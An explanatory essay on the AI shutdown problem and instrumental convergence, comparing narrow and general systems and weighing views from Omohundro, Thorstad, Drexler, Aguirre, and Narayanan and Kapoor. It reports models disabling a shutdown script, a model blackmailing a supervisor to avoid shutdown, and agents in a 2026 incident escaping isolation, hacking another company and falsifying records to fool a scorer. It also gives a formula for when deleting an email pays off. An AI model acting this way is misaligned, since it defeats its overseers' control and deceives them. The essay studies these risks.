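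The argument goes back to Omohundro (2008), who begins with a robot that plays chess. He claims that it will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety unless its makers take special precautions. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) explains that a robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on because it can't play when it is off.

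A chess-playing robot can have a reason to stay on without fearing death, because staying on is useful for playing chess, as it is for nearly any other goal. Philosophers call such an aim a convergent instrumental goal, because it serves many different final goals. Bostrom (2012) made this a general thesis and also proposed that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. If both theses are true, making a system more intelligent will not by itself give it better goals, and may make it harder to switch off.

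Suppose a household assistant that files the tax return and teaches the children chemistry has only one goal, to save the family money, and it comes across an email offering the parents a replacement assistant. It can work out that the email matters for its goal, even though it is not about money the assistant manages. It can also predict what the parents will do if they never see the offer. A chess program has neither ability, and both are part of what people mean by strong AI.

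The philosopher Elliott Thornley turned the argument into a theorem in 2024, which Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out. A simple version uses expected savings. Let U be what the assistant expects to save if it stays on, and P what the family will save if they switch it off. Let g be the chance that they switch it off if it does nothing, and f the lower chance if it deletes the email. Doing nothing is worth (1 − g)U + gP, and deleting the email is worth (1 − f)U + fP. The gain from deleting it is therefore

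(g − f) × (U − P)

If U is €3,000, P is €1,000, and deleting the email cuts the chance of a switch-off from 50% to 10%, the gain is 0.4 × €2,000, or €800. The gain is positive whenever the assistant expects to do better by staying on and can make a switch-off less likely.

The theorem assumes that the assistant judges tampering only by its results, but an assistant could also give weight to the parents' wishes. If it valued those wishes at more than €800, it would leave the email alone. Thorstad compares this to walking his dog, who picks up something disgusting and drops it when asked. The dog would rather eat it, but he may prefer to drop it once someone has asked him to.

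Designers would like a system that shuts down when asked, does not try to prevent the request, and otherwise does its job well. A system that does nothing meets the first two conditions, but meeting all three is harder, and Thorstad argues that the technical solutions proposed so far greatly reduce performance.

He also thinks the argument needs more premises before it supports fears of a catastrophe. Staying on may help with one goal but conflict with others, so whether a system would try to stay on depends on all its goals and how it weighs them. A catastrophe would also hinder many goals, such as saving money for a family, because the family could die. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) identifies another missing step, from avoiding shutdown to taking power away from people. A system might avoid shutdown by hiding a copy of itself on a rented server, without taking power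 from anyone.

Other philosophers accept part of the argument. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that even an agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to preserve those desires and to prefer choices that leave less to chance. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, sees some truth in the claim that agents will seek power but doubts that it predicts much, because one often can't tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. He thinks the claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, but nobody has built such an agent.

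### What a chess program lacks

An ordinary chess program would not resist shutdown as Omohundro's robot would. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a Responsible Intelligent Systems blog post from Utrecht University, explains that the program's goal has meaning only within the set of possibilities it searches. The program receives a position, compares the legal moves and returns one. No legal move affects the switch on the wall, so the program gains nothing by avoiding shutdown. A faster computer lets it look further ahead in the game, but it still does not consider anything outside the game.

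Omohundro's argument could apply to a robot that has a model of its owner, its plug and its future games. Such a robot is well on the way from a narrow system to a general one.

A search is harder to confine when its success is measured by real-world effects. *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion* (Krakovna, 2015) describes an experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used simulated evolution to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The process produced a makeshift radio that picked up a signal from nearby computers. Nothing in the search represented those computers, but it kept whichever circuits gave the best output, and one of them happened to work as an aerial.

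A trading program that learns from its profits could develop a weak form of shutdown avoidance. Suppose the firm halts the program whenever its orders trigger a risk alarm, and it earns less on those days. After many halts, it might learn to avoid such orders and so be halted less often, without having any representation of the off switch. This would be worrying if the program learned to take risks that the alarm does not detect. But it can only place orders, so it cannot disconnect the alarm, write to the staff or copy itself to another firm.

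Switching off a narrow program works if somebody does it in time. Knight Capital's staff were slow to disconnect their router, but the router did not prevent them from doing so. Loss of control in such cases is local or brief, and its causes are mostly human.

### Could narrow systems cause a catastrophe?

A narrow system that never resists being switched off can still do enormous harm if nobody switches it off. A government might use such systems to recognise faces, read messages and pick out likely opponents. Dictators have always needed large numbers of police and informers for this work, and some of them refused to cooperate or changed sides. The more of the work software does, the fewer people a dictator has to keep loyal. Narrow systems could also write propaganda tailored to each voter. In these cases the system works as its users intend, so the danger is misuse rather than loss of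 control.

A single program might also come to run an essential service, such as a country's electricity grid, and fail everywhere at once. This could be disastrous, but only if people had first put one program in charge and let the manual backup deteriorate. Engineers know this kind of danger well from other equipment. Similarly, opposing automated weapons could escalate a conflict only if armed forces had placed them near each other and authorized them to fire.

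Krakovna's article is about general AI, so it does not support the idea that narrow AI could end in catastrophe, even though its argument does not depend on an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines. Two of its six dangers are that advanced systems would develop aims such as self-preservation, and that a general system could break into thousands of computers and copy itself. A narrow system such as a lift controller can do neither. Krakovna uses narrow systems like the accidental radio only to warn that a general system's surprises would probably be far worse.

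The most developed argument is in *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), which sorts the ways AI could harm whole societies according to who is responsible. The first type is harm for which nobody is primarily responsible, and the paper cites the flash crash of 2010 as an example.

They then describe a hypothetical program that predicts whether someone is likely to be arrested within the next year. Employers use it to reject applicants, and police use it to decide whom to investigate. Suppose it flags 1,000 people who are no more likely to commit crimes than anyone else, and that 20 of them would normally be arrested in a year. Employers turn them away, a few start to steal, the police watch all of them more closely, and arrests rise to 40. The next version is trained on these arrests, so its prediction looks correct to an inspector who checks only its accuracy.

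The program in this story is narrow. The harm occurs only if employers and police also rely on the same predictions and the courts fail to stop them. It would be a grave injustice to a minority, but humanity would survive it.

Critch and Russell imagine larger-scale harm from a "production web". Companies buy software that recommends business decisions, and managers gradually let it run their departments. Firms that keep people in charge cannot compete. Automated companies in mining, construction and transport begin to supply each other, and their goals drift from what people need. By the time everyone realises this, the companies supply too many necessities for anyone to stop them safely, and they are using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

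People in this story cannot switch the companies off because they depend on them for food, not because any program resists shutdown, which is the obstacle Omohundro describes. The story still requires software that can do almost any human job, including improving itself. That software is either strong AI or a collection of narrower systems that are as capable when combined.

| Possible catastrophe | What it needs besides narrow software | Would switching the software off help? |
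|---|---|---|
| Repressive government | Rulers who want it and enough people who obey | Yes, but the rulers hold the switch |
| Failure of an essential service | One program in charge everywhere and no working backup | Only if people can run the service by hand |
| Escalation between automated weapons | Opposing forces close together, with permission to fire | Only if both sides do it |
| Self-fulfilling predictions | Employers and police who rely on the same program | Yes, once someone notices the harm |
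| Production web | Software that can do almost any job | At a terrible cost, because people depend on it |

A narrow system can thus contribute to a catastrophe, but in each case people have to give it unusual power or connect it to many other systems. Regulators can address those conditions before anything goes wrong. For example, they can require a manual backup for the grid without settling questions about machine intelligence.

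### General-purpose models with a single job

Many companies now use a general-purpose model for a single job. A delivery firm, for example, might use one to answer questions about late parcels. An older parcel-tracking program could only look up a number, but the model could also write computer code or a threatening letter if prompted. The model meets only half of the definition of a narrow system, because its use is narrow but its abilities are not.

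Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 leading models a list of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut it down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got round the shutdown and answered further problems in 88 to 95% of runs. Although their task was narrow, these models were able to find and disable the script.

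When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown, the rate of resistance fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when they told it that shutdown took priority over everything else.

Thorstad finds the initial result unsurprising, because the models were instructed to finish the problems and given no indication that the shutdown mattered. He also points out that this was one study of one harmless task, and that most of the resistance came from one model. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that three leading models stopped resisting altogether when they were told exactly how to shut themselves down, or when they were told that a more capable system would replace them.

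That last result may not be strong evidence against Omohundro. A system that wanted to survive should resist replacement most of all, but under the formula for the household assistant, a model that cares only about the work gains nothing by staying on if a better system takes over, because P is then at least as high as U. The experiments cannot distinguish a model that cares about the work from one that is simply following the clearest instruction. They tested models from 2025, and later ones may behave differently.

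In another test, Anthropic's Claude 4 handled a fictional company's emails. It learned from them that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and that he was having an affair, and it threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. The invented situation made blackmail easy, so the test does not show how often a model would blackmail someone in real work. But the model had to connect two unrelated emails and predict how a person would react to a threat, which the chess program cannot do.

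### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 a bounded task led to harm outside a test. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find weaknesses in software, in an environment it had meant to isolate from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models escaped this environment, communicated through unauthorised channels and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, about 1,200 agents (copies of the models) exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

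No person had told the models to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) calls their actions an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the test. METR found that many of the agents had received impossible tasks by mistake and had looked for ways to cheat. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, but they had misunderstood the scoring, so the attack did not raise their results. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task and joined in anyway.

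OpenAI compares this to the CoastRunners boat, whose score also left out part of what people wanted. But the boat could only steer around a lagoon, while the agents could use any computer they managed to enter. Although OpenAI had asked them to do only a limited task, the task did not restrict their behaviour.

The incident gives mixed support to Omohundro's predictions. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected passwords and access that might be useful to the group, which resembles the drive for resources he predicted. Others agreed to experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts, which does not fit the drive for self-preservation he also predicted. In the cases METR saw, agents that tried to falsify their records did so to fool the automatic scorer, not people.

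OpenAI's loss of control over the agents was also local. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, and OpenAI began to contain them a week later. OpenAI had warning signs well before then. One of its teams had noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, and in late June security staff traced suspicious activity to a test but advised that there was no need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. Knight Capital's staff had likewise overlooked warning emails.

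The evidence has limits. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI, had to rely on AI systems that often made mistakes for much of the reading, and did not examine the company's safeguards. OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report, although the investigators say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. The models also ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products have, and the one mainly responsible was never meant for release. One of the investigators still called the attack "a major warning shot" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026).

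### Three views of where the danger begins

If a narrow job does not make a system safe, the boundary must lie elsewhere, and Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, looks for it in how developers organise AI. He expects highly capable AI to arrive as a large collection of services, each with a bounded task, rather than as one agent with goals of its own. In his example, a translation service could become better than any human translator and use extensive knowledge of the world, yet still only translate. Other services would develop new services under human guidance. Drexler thinks that general agents would add little value to this, and that competition gives people little reason to hand strategic decisions to machines.

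However, he warns that such services could help criminals, addict their users and make it easier to build dangerous agents. He also says that researchers need to study how to stop a set of services from behaving like an agent.

The main objection is that customers seem to want agents. Someone who needs a trip booked would rather give the whole job to one system than coordinate separate flight, hotel and payment services. The Hugging Face incident also shows that a company can offer a bounded service using a model whose abilities are not bounded. Drexler could answer that OpenAI's test did not follow his advice to restrict the information and resources each service receives. That advice is good, but relying on it makes his view more a recommendation than a forecast.

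In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, places the boundary elsewhere, arguing that the greatest danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaGo Zero is very intelligent at Go but not general. A driverless taxi is autonomous but only drives. A chatbot that answers questions may be general and intelligent, but it has little autonomy until someone lets it act. The agents in the Hugging Face incident had a good deal of all three properties, which fits his account well.

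Each of Aguirre's three properties comes in degrees, and a company can change one of them quickly. Giving the chatbot a password and permission to run programs may take only an afternoon, and a regulator's earlier classification of it as safe would then be wrong. The account could also make people too relaxed about systems that lack one or more of the properties. An autonomous weapon with no general abilities can still kill a busload of civilians. The three properties are useful for deciding which systems need the closest attention, but the absence of one does not show that a system is safe.

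Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, doubt that there is a special boundary. They regard AI as "normal technology", comparable to electricity, over which people and organisations can and should keep control. They argue that loss of control requires two steps. A system must gain power as its capability grows, then use that power against people's interests. Writers who fear superintelligence mostly try to prevent the second step by giving the system good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent the first through measures such as audits, monitoring, circuit breakers, reversible actions, and limiting each system's access to what its task requires.

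"AI as Normal Technology", by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, calls catastrophe from misaligned AI a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could find out, as astronomers did with an asteroid that had seemed to have a 2% chance of hitting the Earth. They argue that an organisation will not trust a system with important decisions until it has proved itself in minor ones, so a robot that stole paperclips because it was told to fetch them quickly would not be given more important work. They also note that Waymo, which was cautious, overtook more careless rivals such as Uber. They expect systems like the CoastRunners boat to be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world.

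The Hugging Face agents gained nothing from their scores, yet they broke into another company. Nobody had promoted them to a position of trust, and they took access without permission. This counts against the claim that organisations will test a system on small tasks before it can do serious harm, because in this case the harm came from the test.

Narayanan and Kapoor can reasonably reply that OpenAI responded with stricter isolation, tighter access and more monitoring, the kinds of measures they recommend, and that people did regain control. The incident therefore counts more against their confidence in organisations than against their advice. Their essay also leaves out military AI, where a government may accept risks that a taxi company could not.

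### Which lessons apply to narrow systems

The most useful lesson for narrow systems is that describing a system's task does not limit what the system can do. A pricing program, for example, should have permission only to change prices within a set range. Enforced limits matter for simple programs too, as Knight Capital's unenforced position limit showed.

Systems also need a safe way to stop when they cannot complete a task. OpenAI found that its agents hardly ever abandoned tasks, even seemingly impossible ones, and that some took increasing risks instead. A driverless taxi that cannot work out what a junction requires should have an alternative to guessing. It can stop, but the power failure in San Francisco showed that many stopped taxis can block a city's streets. Somebody must also have the authority to halt a system in response to an early warning, before anyone fully understands the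 cause.

Other lessons about strong AI do not apply to narrow systems. A lift controller cannot deceive an inspector or recruit other lifts, so its makers would do better to spend money on testing its doors than on guarding against either.

A system that lacks understanding also needs a different remedy from one that understands and acts anyway. The Waymo car that tried to get past police vehicles apparently had no representation of why they were there, and engineers may be able to add one. The Hugging Face agents' own reasoning described the attack as out of scope, so telling them again might not have been enough. Krakovna made this point about general AI in 2015, using the example that people still eat sweets even though they understand that evolution gave them a taste for sugar because it once helped them survive.

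A company can move from one situation to the other without noticing. If the delivery firm replaces its old tracking program with a general-purpose model, customers will ask the same questions as before. But the old program may have had a password for the whole customer database. This was fairly harmless when the program could only look up a number, and a general-purpose model with the same password could do more.
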